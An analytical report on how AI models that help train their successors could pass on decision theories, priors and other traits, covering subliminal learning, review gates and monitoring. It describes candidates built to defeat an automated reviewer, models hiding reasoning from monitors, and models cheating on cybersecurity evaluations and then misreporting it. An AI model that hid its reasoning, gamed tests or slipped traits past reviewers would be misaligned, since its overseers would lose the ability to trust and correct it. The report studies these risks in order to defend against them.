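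Some people in the industry expect the remaining human role to shrink quickly. Elon Musk said in March 2026 that each of xAI's Grok models "is built by the one before it", though not yet automatically, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?*. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, sees a more than 60% chance that an AI will fully train its successor by the end of 2028.

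Models are also getting better at choosing experiments. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test based on 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude took a wrong turn. Anthropic showed various Claude models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. The best model of November 2025 won 51% of these comparisons, and the best of April 2026 won 64%.

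The researchers' choices were easy to beat because Anthropic picked moments when the researchers had gone wrong. The use of Claude as judge matters more here, because if the judge and the models it scores make the same mistakes about which possibilities deserve a test, the score won't show it.

In another project, Claude agents worked on whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. In about a week, two human researchers recovered 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's best. The agents recovered 97% in 800 hours of combined work. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the agents designed every experiment. The agents' method didn't carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

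### Commitments that come out of training

The designers in the toy models calculate which decision theory or prior to give their successors, but nobody does this for a language model. Engineers set up a network with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which training changes until the model's outputs resemble the examples or earn high grades. The model's ways of weighing evidence and choosing actions result from this process, so its developers can't look in the code to find its prior or check whether it follows causal decision theory.

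A model that helps with the work therefore has much less control over its successor than the designers in the toy models have. It can't calculate how 10,000 training examples will change the way the successor treats a one-in-a-billion risk. It might fail to pass on a commitment it would choose to preserve, or pass on one it hasn't identified in itself.

The next model also has no single designer. In August, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time, alongside its staff, and the next model also learns from a huge amount of human writing. One agent's odd habit could disappear among so many influences. But if the agents are copies of the same model, they probably share many habits, and their small influences could add up.

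The routes by which a commitment might pass to a successor nevertheless match work that language models already do. Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* lists several examples from Anthropic's filing: Claude runs experiments, generates and processes training data, automates evaluations and safety audits, and writes and reviews code. The commitments in the last column are invented examples.

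| Route | Real step | What could slip through |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Claude writes code for building models | A standard learning rule that credits an action only with later rewards, which Casper expects to discourage updateless behaviour |
| Training data | Claude generates and processes data | A filter that removes discussions of very unlikely disasters as noise |
| Grading | Claude runs automated evaluations and ranks answers | Lower marks for an answer that doubts its own conclusion |
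| Written specification | Earlier Claude models comment on the constitution | Wording that encourages a model to trust its later judgement |
| Choice of experiments | Claude proposes and runs tests | No test in which a predictor relies on an old copy of the model |

A person who read the filter's code would probably see a decision about data quality, as the model that wrote it did.

### Passing on a preference through numbers

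The clearest evidence that a model can pass on a trait by accident comes from subliminal learning. Cloud and colleagues found this effect when a model trained on another model's lists of numbers acquired the other model's preference for owls. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* describes experiments in which researchers instructed a teacher model to love a particular animal, such as wolves, and discarded any of its answers that contained anything but three-digit numbers. They trained a student model on 10,000 of the remaining answers, then asked it about its favourite animal in 50 different ways, 100 times each.

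In one set of runs, students mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers, up from 8.9% before training. The share was this high only when the test began with the same standard instruction as the training, which told the model that it was Qwen, an assistant made by Alibaba Cloud. Without that instruction, the share was 12.9%. An engineer who tested the student under slightly different conditions could easily conclude that it had inherited nothing.

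Cloud and colleagues found the effect when the teacher and student came from the same base model (the network that developers start from before fine-tuning), but not when the two had independent starting points. Their mathematical explanation applies to small changes.

Suppose the teacher and student start with the same parameters, and learning to love wolves moves the teacher's parameters by a small amount Δ. On any input, the teacher's output will then differ from the student's by about JΔ, where the matrix J records how the output responds to each parameter. A training step that reduces the squared difference moves the student's parameters by a positive multiple of JᵀJΔ. To see how far this goes in the teacher's direction, multiply by Δ:

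ΔᵀJᵀJΔ = ‖JΔ‖²

Because a square can't be negative, imitating the teacher on any input, even a list of numbers, moves the student in the direction the teacher moved or not at all. If the student had started from different parameters, the same change Δ could have a different effect on its network, and the argument would not apply.

### Whether the models must share a base

Several experiments support the condition. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports attempts to pass on a liking for cats, dogs and tigers between two unrelated models, OLMo and Qwen. Qwen students taught by OLMo grew no fonder of the animal. When Qwen taught OLMo, the share of answers naming dogs rose from 11.9% to 13.2%, the share naming cats barely changed, and the share naming tigers fell from 11.3% to 6.2%.

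Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* that a shared base is not strictly necessary. They used small models, many with 160 million parameters, from families whose developers had published versions with different starting parameters or training data. For each combination, they trained many students and counted those that showed a stronger preference for the target animal than every control student. The control students had trained on numbers generated by a teacher without the preference.

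| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among those students, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting parameters, data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting parameters, data in the same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
| One Pythia, one OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

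Transfer between different models was usually tiny, but one student's preference rose by 61.1 points when both starting parameters and data order differed.

This suggests that the risk is greatest when a model produces training data for another version built on the same base. A new generation that starts from fresh parameters should pick up much less this way, though it could still learn from anything explicit in its predecessor's text. The experiments with paraphrased text show that a teacher's preference can be passed on even when the text doesn't agree with it.

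Tang and colleagues also weaken the claim that the effect is an artefact of LoRA. They got a preference to transfer in Pythia, a small model, while training every parameter instead of only the small add-on that LoRA trains. Full training might still suppress the effect in the larger models where *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* found no effect.

To find out what carried the preference, Tang and colleagues replaced every number in the teaching data with one drawn at random, preserving only the teacher's overall frequencies. This preserved 40–92% of the transfer in Pythia and 5–36% in OLMo. So a good part of the signal can lie in how often each number appears, which a filter that checks one list at a time would not detect.

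The researchers also tested a method in which the student writes the text and the teacher supplies its probabilities for each next word. Developers increasingly use this method in the later stages of training. The teacher can still pass on its preference for particular animals, even though it writes none of the text. When the researchers removed animal names from the scoring, the transfer dropped sharply, but some remained in the same-model case.

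A strong preference in the teacher didn't guarantee a strong one in the student. Documents written in the first person gave the teacher a stronger preference for the animal, but less of it passed to the student. Engineers who want to know what a successor will inherit therefore have to measure the successor rather than rely on measurements of the designer.

Passing on a decision theory is very different from passing on a liking for wolves, because the liking shows up in a single word while a decision theory is a pattern across many choices. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) raises a further doubt. The teachers in earlier studies always liked the thing in question, so those studies can't distinguish a student that has acquired the preference from one that is simply more likely to mention wolves. A student of a CDT teacher might similarly talk more about causes and still take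 one box in Newcomb's problem.

### What models do when they face something like themselves

Researchers have tested decision theories directly in language models, though mostly one model at a time. Oesterheld and colleagues found in 2025 that more capable models tend to have more favourable attitudes to evidential decision theory. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's 2026 evaluations of Claude Opus 4.7 found the same correlation. A model's attitude here means the answer it favours when the theories disagree, not its ability to work out what each theory recommends.

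The trend is some evidence against simple copying, because attitudes wouldn't shift with capability if each model had inherited exactly its predecessor's attitude. Better reasoners may find the arguments for EDT more convincing, or they may have absorbed more of the online writing in which one-boxers are well represented. The correlation is consistent with both explanations. If the first is right, attitudes might keep moving toward EDT as models improve, but if the second is right, they would depend on what happened to be in the training data.

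Kundu and colleagues looked at choices as well as attitudes. They put nine models in a one-off prisoner's dilemma and told each how similar the other player was to it, from 0% to 100%. They collected ten answers at each level of similarity.

When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time. When the prompt gave a similarity score, six models always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every level, even against an identical player. Claude Haiku 4.5's cooperation rate peaked at 70% when similarity was 80%, and it never cooperated at higher similarity. GPT-4o mixed cooperation and defection throughout.

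In their written reasoning, the models mostly said they were trying to get the best result for themselves and rarely mentioned the total benefit to both players, which suggests that they weren't cooperating only out of friendliness. As the similarity score rose, more of them reasoned as an EDT agent would, that a similar player would probably make the same choice and so cooperating was the better option. GPT 5.4 mini tended to reason like a CDT agent, treating the other player as a separate decision-maker whom it couldn't influence.

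Models that agree about this can still calculate the expected payoffs differently. In the earlier example, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. Let s be the chance that the other player copies your choice. If she would otherwise defect, cooperating is worth 2s and defecting is worth 1, so cooperating is better when s is above 50%. If she would otherwise do the opposite of what you do, defecting is worth s + 3(1 − s), and cooperating is better only when s is above 75%. Kundu and colleagues saw models make both assumptions, the first much more often. So a successor could inherit its predecessor's EDT-like reasoning and still behave differently against the same opponent, because it assumes something different about what the opponent does when she doesn't copy.

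Other results make it doubtful that the models follow any one theory consistently. Gemini, Grok and Qwen cooperated even when the prompt said only that a similarity score existed but was unavailable. Gemini and Claude responded to scores that were random noise. Some models cooperated less when the prompt described the same information as a measure of difference, although an ideal EDT agent would ignore the wording.

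When the models judged their similarity for themselves by reading each other's answers and reasoning, they consistently concluded that they were very alike. This could matter for self-trust, because a model that judges its successor to be a near-copy because the reasoning sounds familiar may rely on it too readily.

This game also can't separate EDT from UDT, since both favour cooperating with a close enough copy. Counterfactual mugging could.

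### Models that reconsider their priorities

The designers in the toy models keep the same priorities throughout the design work. A language model's priorities might change partway through a long project, which could lead it to build the successor to fit the new ones.

Lucassen, Henry and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment*, proposed a way this could happen. They picture an agent's plans as a stack, which might run from "serve the operators" at the top, through "build them a flood warner" and "make it faster", to "drop the unlikely hypotheses" at the bottom. To do long tasks well, an agent has to notice when a plan isn't working and return to a higher-level one.

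Their rule for when to step back is the counterfactual priority change criterion. The agent should step back if planning again from some item on the stack, with everything it now knows, would change what it is doing at this moment. If it stepped back earlier, it would waste time arriving at the same plan again, and if it waited longer, it would waste time on a plan it was going to abandon.

An agent that applied this rule everywhere would also apply it to "serve the operators". If it had never examined that priority and would reject it if it did, becoming a better planner would make it less safe. The same habit could also do good, since an agent that stepped back from "make it faster" might realise that its cut-off affected more than speed.

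Lucassen and colleagues tested some ingredients of this process on the models of the time. In the first experiment, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had to start solving quadratic equations by factoring, which wouldn't work, but could then switch to the quadratic formula. At regular intervals in the transcript, the researchers asked the model whether it should change its approach. If the model followed the rule, it should start answering yes just before it switched. GPT-4 showed this pattern, but GPT-3.5 didn't. The result depends somewhat on the wording of the question, since different versions got noticeably different answers and the researchers had no good reason to prefer the one they used.

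In another experiment, models repeatedly chose among three gambling machines with average payouts of 50, 100 and 150. GPT-3.5 did worst, but the versions of GPT-4 showed no clear trend.

The last experiment used cards from the game Dominion. The researchers asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 which card they preferred in each pair from a set of six, and looked for cycles, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. GPT-4 had far fewer cycles. When told of one, GPT-4 always chose to remove the cycle, under all six wordings of the question, while GPT-3.5 sometimes kept it.

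None of this shows a model reversing its goals. Making one's preferences about playing cards more consistent is sensible and has little to do with abandoning the operators. Lucassen and colleagues saw two ways to interpret the trend. More capable models might be approaching a stable set of preferences under which they accept correction, or they might be losing the inconsistencies that had kept them correctable.

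Both models are long out of date, and newer models have the skill that the argument depends on. In March 2024, Claude Opus 3 could complete software tasks that take a person about four minutes. Two years later, Claude Opus 4.6 managed tasks of 12 hours, according to Anthropic. A model could hardly complete tasks that long without abandoning plans that fail, but the length of its tasks doesn't show whether it would also abandon its highest priorities. A direct test would be to give a model a long design project, prompt it at intervals to reconsider each level of its plan, and check whether the successor it specified at the end differed from the one it would have specified at the start.

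### Tracing a decision theory from teacher to student

An experiment could combine the methods of subliminal learning with decision-theory puzzles to test whether a decision theory passes from one model to another. Researchers would train three teachers from one base model to choose as CDT, EDT and UDT respectively recommend. Each teacher would then produce material unrelated to decision theory, such as computer code or answers to chemistry questions. The researchers would remove anything that mentioned predictors, boxes or copies and train students on the rest. They would also train control students on material from an untouched copy of the base model.

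The experiment would need to compare the students' answers across several puzzles, not only how often they take one box. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) introduces a "trait-transfer matrix", which records how much each trait in a teacher raises every trait in its students. This is useful because a teacher that prefers emerald may also make its students more likely to give related answers. Here the matrix would have a row for each teacher and a column for each decision theory's pattern of answers across the puzzles. If students of the CDT teacher defected against copies of themselves but were no more likely to take both boxes, they would have picked up something like selfishness instead of CDT.

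A fourth teacher could help show whether students acquire a teacher's attitude to a concept or only the concept itself. It would discuss causal decision theory (CDT) constantly while rejecting it. If its students became more likely to follow CDT, they would have acquired the concept without the teacher's attitude to it. Some of the test questions should also look nothing like philosophy, since a model that recognises Newcomb's problem may repeat what it has read. A question about whether to keep a promise to a business partner with an accurate record of past behaviour would be harder to recognise.

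Researchers can sometimes give a model a trait by adding a fixed "steering vector" to its internal activity as it runs. As an easier first test, they could look for a vector that makes a model choose consistently like a CDT agent. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* reports that traits that steering vectors couldn't induce didn't pass to students either, so if no vector worked, subliminal transfer of CDT would look unlikely. But Tang and colleagues found that in their models this test predicted little once they accounted for the strength of the teacher's preference.

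The researchers would have to measure a prior differently, because asking a student for a probability would show only whether it had learned to repeat a number. Suppose one teacher starts with odds of a thousand to one against a dam being cracked, and another with a million to one. The researchers would give students of both teachers the same independent sensor readings, each twice as likely if the dam is cracked as if it is not. Ten readings should shift the odds towards a crack by a factor of 1,024. A student that had inherited the first prior would then think a crack about as likely as not, while one that had inherited the second would still put the odds at nearly a thousand to one against. A student that had inherited a cut-off would not change its odds, however many readings it saw.

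The researchers could repeat all of this with students built on a different base model, and with each student teaching the next. They could then check whether a commitment fades over the generations, and whether it corrects itself when they train each student further on ordinary tasks.

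## Reviewing a successor before it is built

A commitment that slips into a proposed successor does little harm if someone notices it and rejects the successor before it is built. A review gate is any procedure that accepts or rejects a proposed successor, such as an engineer reading the flood warner's code or a set of automated tests. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser et al., October 2026) proves that no automated gate can judge every possible proposal correctly. Priors and decision theories are even harder to review, for reasons mostly unrelated to the theorem.

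### A gate that must always answer

The paper treats each AI as a program. A gate takes the current program p and a proposed replacement q, and answers "accept" or "reject". It must answer for every pair, since a review that runs forever approves nothing. There is also a true score J, which measures how good each program really is, though perhaps no computer could calculate it. The replacement is an improvement if J(q) is higher than J(p). One would want a gate to have two properties:

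- It is sound if everything it accepts is an improvement.
- It is complete if it accepts every improvement.

(For the dam controller, "sound" described a theory whose theorems are all true. Here it describes a gate's acceptances.)

Theorem 1 is that no gate can be both. The proof uses a simple score J, which is 1 if the program stops and outputs 1 when given the input 0, and is 0 otherwise.

1. Suppose a sound and complete gate exists. Let p be a program that outputs 0, so its score is 0.
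2. Let q be a program that first runs the gate on the question of whether q should replace p. If the gate accepts, q outputs 0. If the gate rejects, q outputs 1.
3. If the gate accepts q, then q scores 0, which is no better than p. The gate is not sound.
4. If the gate rejects q, then q scores 1, which is better than p. The gate is not complete.
5. The gate always answers, so one of these must happen, which contradicts step 1.

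A theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene guarantees that a program like q, which runs the gate on itself, exists. For any mechanical recipe that turns one program into another, some program behaves exactly as its rewritten version does. The recipe here takes a program e and produces one that runs the gate on e, then outputs 0 if the gate accepts e and 1 if it doesn't.

A candidate can be built to behave well if its reviewer would reject it and badly if its reviewer would accept it. For example, a floodgate controller could carry a copy of the inspector's checklist, apply it to itself, and work properly only if it would fail the inspection.

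The proof uses a simple score only for convenience. It works for any score that depends on what a program does rather than how its code is written, as long as some programs score higher than others. Average reward in a changing environment is one example. Moser and colleagues acknowledge that the mathematics is old and that the first theorem is close to a restatement of Rice's theorem from 1953. They also wrote the main proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check them.

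### Ways around the theorem that fail

The gate also fails at an easier task than judging every proposal, which is to return one improvement from a list whenever the list contains any. It fails because the list can include a proposal whose output depends on the gate's choice. Suppose the list consists of q followed by endless copies of p, and q outputs 0 if the gate picks it and 1 otherwise. If the gate picks q, then q is not an improvement. If it returns nothing, it has missed an improvement, and if it returns a copy of p, it has returned something no better than p.

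Theorem 1 also rules out gates that use randomness. Suppose a gate flips coins, and accepts improvements at least two thirds of the time and other proposals at most one third of the time. A deterministic program could work through every possible run of coin flips and accept a proposal whenever the gate accepts it at least half the time. That program would be a sound and complete gate, which the theorem says cannot exist.

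Keeping the gate secret is more useful in practice, since a designer that can't see the gate can't deliberately build a bad candidate that passes it. Such a candidate still exists, though, and the secret tends to leak, because a designer can learn to predict the gate from its past verdicts or from a reviewer's comments.

If a review wrongly passes 1% of faulty designs, and its errors are independent, an AI designer that submits 100 faulty versions has a 63% chance of getting at least one through, even if it isn't trying to fool anyone.

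### What the theorem does not show

The theorem rules out only a gate that is both sound and complete. A gate can still be sound if it rejects some good designs, and the simplest such gate rejects every design.

A better one accepts a replacement only if it comes with a proof that it is an improvement, as the Gödel machine does. If the proof system is sound, no bad design gets through. But the gate will miss infinitely many real improvements. To prove that q beats p, one sometimes has to prove that p never stops running, and no proof system can establish every fact of that kind. (Löb's theorem, which kept the dam controller from approving its equal, is a related limit on proof.)

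Someone who mainly fears bad successors could accept turning down some good ones. A company that has spent a lot on a new model will find this harder, and the theorem gives no estimate of how often a cautious gate would reject a good successor.

The theorem is also a worst-case result, so it doesn't imply that any particular review will fail or that self-improvement can't work. It applies only to automated gates. A person is not a program guaranteed to return an answer, so a gate that consults a person falls outside the theorem. Moser and colleagues conclude that some decisions should rest on something outside the automated loop. But consulting a person adds little if she approves whatever the automated reviewer has accepted, because the gate then gives the same answers as it would without her.

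### Bounded tests and a falling true score

The impossibility also disappears if people set limits in advance. Suppose the gate runs each program for at most T steps, considers at most B proposals, and allows a fixed time for producing each one. It can then try every candidate and return the first that does better than the current program within the limit, so it will find an improvement if the candidates include one. The trap no longer works, because q would have to run the whole gate inside itself. That takes more than T steps, so q runs out of time and scores 0.

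These guarantees cover the tested score, which counts only answers given in time, but not the true score. *The Self-Improvement Problem* includes an example in which the two scores move in opposite directions. A test has ten tasks and a time limit. The starting program gets all ten right, but always too late to count. Each new version answers one more task in time and gets one more task wrong.

| Version | Right in time | Right but too late | Wrong | Tested score | True score |
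|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

A gate that evaluates the tested score without error accepts all five updates, although the last version can do only half of what the original could. None of the programs refers to the gate or tries to deceive it.

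The remedy in this example is to repeat the test occasionally with a longer time limit, which would make the late answers visible again. Nobody yet knows how fast the true score could fall if the designer adapted to the schedule of longer tests.

The flood warner's cut-off was a similar trade, since it gained speed by giving up a case that didn't count in the tests. However, a longer time limit would not have exposed the trade. The lost tasks in the table are still part of the test, but the flood records contained no burst dam, so the flood warner would have passed however long the engineer let it run.

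### Why a prior is harder to review than a skill

The theorem assumes that a true score exists, even if nobody can compute it. It is doubtful that a decision theory has one. Someone who includes Newcomb's problem in a benchmark has to decide which answer is correct. If the predictor relies on an old scan, a defender of CDT will say taking both boxes is correct, while a defender of UDT will say taking one is. Counting the money doesn't settle the dispute, because the two sides disagree about which agents to compare.

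Safety tests have a milder form of this problem. Anthropic wrote that when it calls a model "safer than its predecessor", it means that the model scored better on a set of tests someone built. Ryan, in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, quotes this and adds that results can change with details such as the order of the answer options. Still, people broadly agree that a model shouldn't help someone build a weapon, while there is no comparable agreement about how it should handle a one-in-a-billion risk.

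Reviewers also judge a successor by their own philosophy. Suppose a cracked dam would cause $10 billion of damage that a warning could prevent, and two reviewers consider the flood warner's cut-off. One puts the chance of a crack at one in a billion, so she expects the cut-off to cost $10 and approves it to make the program faster. The other puts the chance at one in 10,000, expects the cut-off to cost $1 million, and rejects it. Both did the arithmetic correctly, but they started from different priors. An AI reviewer with the designer's prior will side with the designer, and so will a hundred copies of it.

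AI reviewers are already part of the process. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes a section in which Claude reviews the company's assessment of the risks. Claude may well catch gaps in the argument, but its review is weak evidence about whether Claude models share a mistaken prior.

AI reviewers can also be too lenient when the standard is undisputed. R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* describes an experiment in which AI agents had six days to work on research questions from unpublished papers. The researchers who wrote those papers graded the two submissions and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had consulted several automated reviewers, which found many of the same faults but mostly recommended only a "weak reject". When these reviewers disagreed, the agents gave too much weight to the most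 lenient one. The experiment was small and used models that are no longer the newest, so it is only modest evidence about present ones. An AI that can choose among reviewers of its philosophy when designing a successor could likewise favor the most lenient.

The cases that reveal a fault may also never come up in testing. If a fault appears in one situation in a million, 10,000 random tests have about a 1% chance of hitting it. A 95% chance would take about three million tests. These figures assume that the tests resemble the situations the successor will meet. Random testing will not produce a case in which someone predicts the AI from an old copy, because a tester has to set that up.

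The test can be easy to run once somebody has thought of the right question. For the flood warner's cut-off, a few seconds of simulated sensor readings would be enough.

### How developers and outsiders review models now

In *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) found that no AI system that developers have disclosed sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors. AI does a growing share of the work, but people still decide what to build and whether to release it. At Anthropic, people also review a new model before the company uses it internally.

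The company's August report considers three kinds of danger: misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated research and development, and chemical and biological weapons. A bad prior could contribute to any of these, but it isn't a separate category. Anthropic has tested at least one Claude model's attitude to evidential decision theory, but there is no agreed standard for judging whether the result counts for or against the model.

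METR, an outside organization, has reviewed parts of Anthropic's risk reports. In May, METR (2026) concluded that the February report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk from automated research. In METR's October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophe was low. They based this mainly on the limits of what the models could do, and much less on safeguards or alignment training. They also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They described their review as relatively lightweight, since it used only the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages but did neither.

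A weak model with a strange attitude to tiny probabilities may be harmless because it is weak. That reasoning is sound for a model already in use, but it doesn't extend to a more capable successor that inherits the attitude.

METR had much better access for two reports it published in November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing. But much of the redacted evidence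 had several plausible interpretations, and outside readers can't judge for themselves which one to accept. This is a serious loss for a philosophical question, because answering one depends mostly on how the evidence is interpreted.

Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that such reviews lack enforcement power. He thinks a company could game its risk report if it wanted to, and that evaluators who work inside the companies have not received the full employee-like access they were promised. METR's published disagreements are some evidence that outside review can be honest, but they don't show that a bad verdict would stop a release.

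### A fourteen-day wait

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants the law to require more than this. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposes risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on how fast AI may improve itself, and a slower pace at the frontier overall. As a voluntary start, Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to make future models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that he recommends 60 to 90 days in general, and that Anthropic may lengthen its own wait over time.

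The wait is experimental, and techtrenches.dev's *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that it exempts work on alignment, security and safety. It objects that Anthropic itself decides what counts as such work and what counts as work on capabilities. The exemption also matters for philosophical commitments, because alignment work includes shaping how the next model reasons and what it trusts. A new model could apparently spend the fourteen days helping with the very work through which it is most likely to pass on its own attitudes.

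Extra time helps with faults that everyone recognises. Anthropic also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, and Amodei said this helped the company find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. In two weeks, reviewers could easily put thousands of philosophical puzzles to a new model, but they would have very little time to agree on what the answers mean.

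Engineers may not have time to review a successor's design at all. Thomas Cao, a professor of technology policy at Tufts University, warns in Cybernews' *AI builds its own successors* that engineers can become "rubber stamps" because they can't check in time what AI agents have done. If engineers merge eight times as much code as before and spend the same hours reading it, each line gets an eighth of the attention, unless an AI does some of the reading. Cao suggests judging human oversight by how long engineers take to notice a problem and recognise how serious it is. By that measure, oversight of philosophical faults looks weak, since an engineer may see the line of code at once and never recognise it as a problem.

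### Reading a model's reasons

A reviewer who can't tell from a model's actions which decision theory it follows might read its reasoning instead. In the prisoner's dilemma experiments with language models, the written reasoning is what suggested that some models thought like EDT agents and one like a CDT agent. Reviewers may not be able to rely on such reasoning for much longer. In December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published the results of its tests of how well people can monitor frontier models. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) explains that it is now common for one AI to monitor another by reading both its actions and its reasoning. In the technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening, some faster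 than they had expected.

One of these properties is that models have needed to write down their working to solve hard problems. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网, a Chinese news site, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The models AISI had tested before it managed problems of about six minutes at most. The expected-value sums in Newcomb's problem take a student perhaps a minute, so those earlier models could probably already do them without written working. Reviewers therefore never had grounds to assume that the written working showed all of a model's reasoning.

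Models are also getting better at controlling what they write. Business Standard's *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests* described in March an OpenAI study in which 13 models changed their written reasoning as instructed in 0.1% to about 15.4% of attempts. AISI found that recent models are better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning, though they struggle to keep doing so over tens of thousands of words. The two studies used different tests, so we can't calculate a rate of change from them. AISI's result also applies only to models told to leave content out, and it is unknown how often models do so unprompted.

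Questioning a successor after it is built can't replace reviewing it beforehand. AISI ran five leading models through 475 cybersecurity tests each, and all five cheated in some of them. *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that, when asked, the models named what they had done and called it wrong less than half the time. AISI doesn't think they were trying to deceive anyone. A model that can't reliably report that it broke a rule seems unlikely to report reliably that it ignores small probabilities, a habit it may never have noticed.

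### What a reviewer could do

A reviewer can notice that a prior has changed without settling which prior is right. She could ask every generation the same philosophical questions: the Newcomb puzzles with new code and with an old scan, counterfactual mugging, and a run of sensor readings about an unlikely fault. Suppose the old model takes one box in 80% of its answers and the new one in 60%. With 100 answers from each, that gap is about three times the standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Detecting a five-point gap as clearly would take well over 1,000 answers from each.

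Anthropic concedes in its report that models may be aware of being tested more often than the company believes, so she should disguise some of the questions as routine work and keep a few secret. A change in the answers might mean that an inherited error is growing or that the reasoning has improved, and she would have to investigate further to find out which.

Requiring a stated reason for each change would have helped with the flood warner. A reviewer who read "removed hypotheses with a prior below one in a million, to save time" could have asked which hypotheses those were. The designer doesn't need to recognize that it is making a philosophical decision, as long as it reports what it did. This works for code and data filters, where there is a definite change to explain, but not for an attitude that emerged from training, because nobody decided on it. The notes also have to be readable.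 One of the researchers who graded the agents' papers found their prose so "dense and heavily hedged" that it often obscured what the agents had done.

Keeping older models lets a reviewer detect slow changes. If the share of one-box answers fell by three percentage points in each generation, every comparison with the previous model would look like noise, but the total drop after ten generations would be 30 points. The reviewer should therefore compare each new model with both its predecessor and the oldest model she has. She can run them side by side on real tasks and have people examine the cases where they disagree. This method won't reveal blind spots the models share, because they will agree in those cases.

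Old copies of a model are also a risk. A tester needs an old copy to check for the weakness that a CDT designer leaves in its successor, but a blackmailer could use one to exploit that weakness. So anyone who archives old models for review has to guard them as carefully as the current one.

Reserving irreversible choices for people would limit the damage from whatever the other measures miss. The new flood warner could issue warnings from its first day, but only a person could order it to blow up a levee, erase the old program or start work on the next successor. Anthropic's risk report likewise treats reversible and irreversible threats separately. However, someone has to list the reserved choices, and a reviewer who thinks the dam can't crack will not include canceling its inspections. Waiting for a person to decide can also have irreversible effects if the river is rising.

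### Is review enough?

People still choose what to build and can refuse to release it, which supports a more hopeful view. A reviewer who refuses whenever she is unsure applies the kind of check that the theorem allows, though she will reject some good models. Her job is also easier than a philosopher's, because she only needs to notice that the new model treats unlikely disasters differently and hold it back until someone can explain why. If the explanation is wrong, people have another chance to discover the error when they review the next model, as long as no one has made an irreversible choice in the meantime.

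I find this convincing for commitments that people have already named, such as a cut-off in a prior or a different response to predictions made from an old scan. Reviewers can test for both with little effort and without settling the argument about Newcomb's problem.

Review is much weaker for a commitment that nobody has thought to ask about, or that reviewers and models share. Language models learned from human writing, and people now use them to help review their successors, so reviewers and models probably share blind spots. Comparing generations won't reveal a fault that was there from the start. Refusing approval when unsure also becomes hard to sustain if reviewers are unsure about every model, as they usually are on philosophical questions. A reviewer who reports that the new model would take two boxes in Newcomb's problem is asking her company to hold back a product over a question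 on which philosophers disagree, and her managers can reasonably ask what result would have satisfied her.

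## Whether an inherited mistake could become permanent

A mistake that gets past every reviewer may still come to light later, when it does some damage or when someone thinks of a better question to ask. Whether it becomes permanent depends on three conditions:

- The fault does not correct itself, however many generations of AI follow.
- No outside party can correct it, or none will.
- Someone has already acted on it in a way that nobody can undo.

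An inherited mistake can do permanent harm through a single irreversible act. If the flood warner misses a crack and the dam bursts, deleting the cut-off the next morning won't restore the town. Without such an act, the fault is permanent only if neither AIs nor people ever correct it. An engineer who can still edit the flood warner could remove a fault that the flood warner would never remove from itself.

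### The argument that values could last for millions of years

The most detailed argument for permanence is about values. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *AGI and Lock-in*, assume that people have built artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a human. They argue that an institution could then pursue almost any goal for at least millions of years, and plausibly for trillions, though they don't claim that this is likely.

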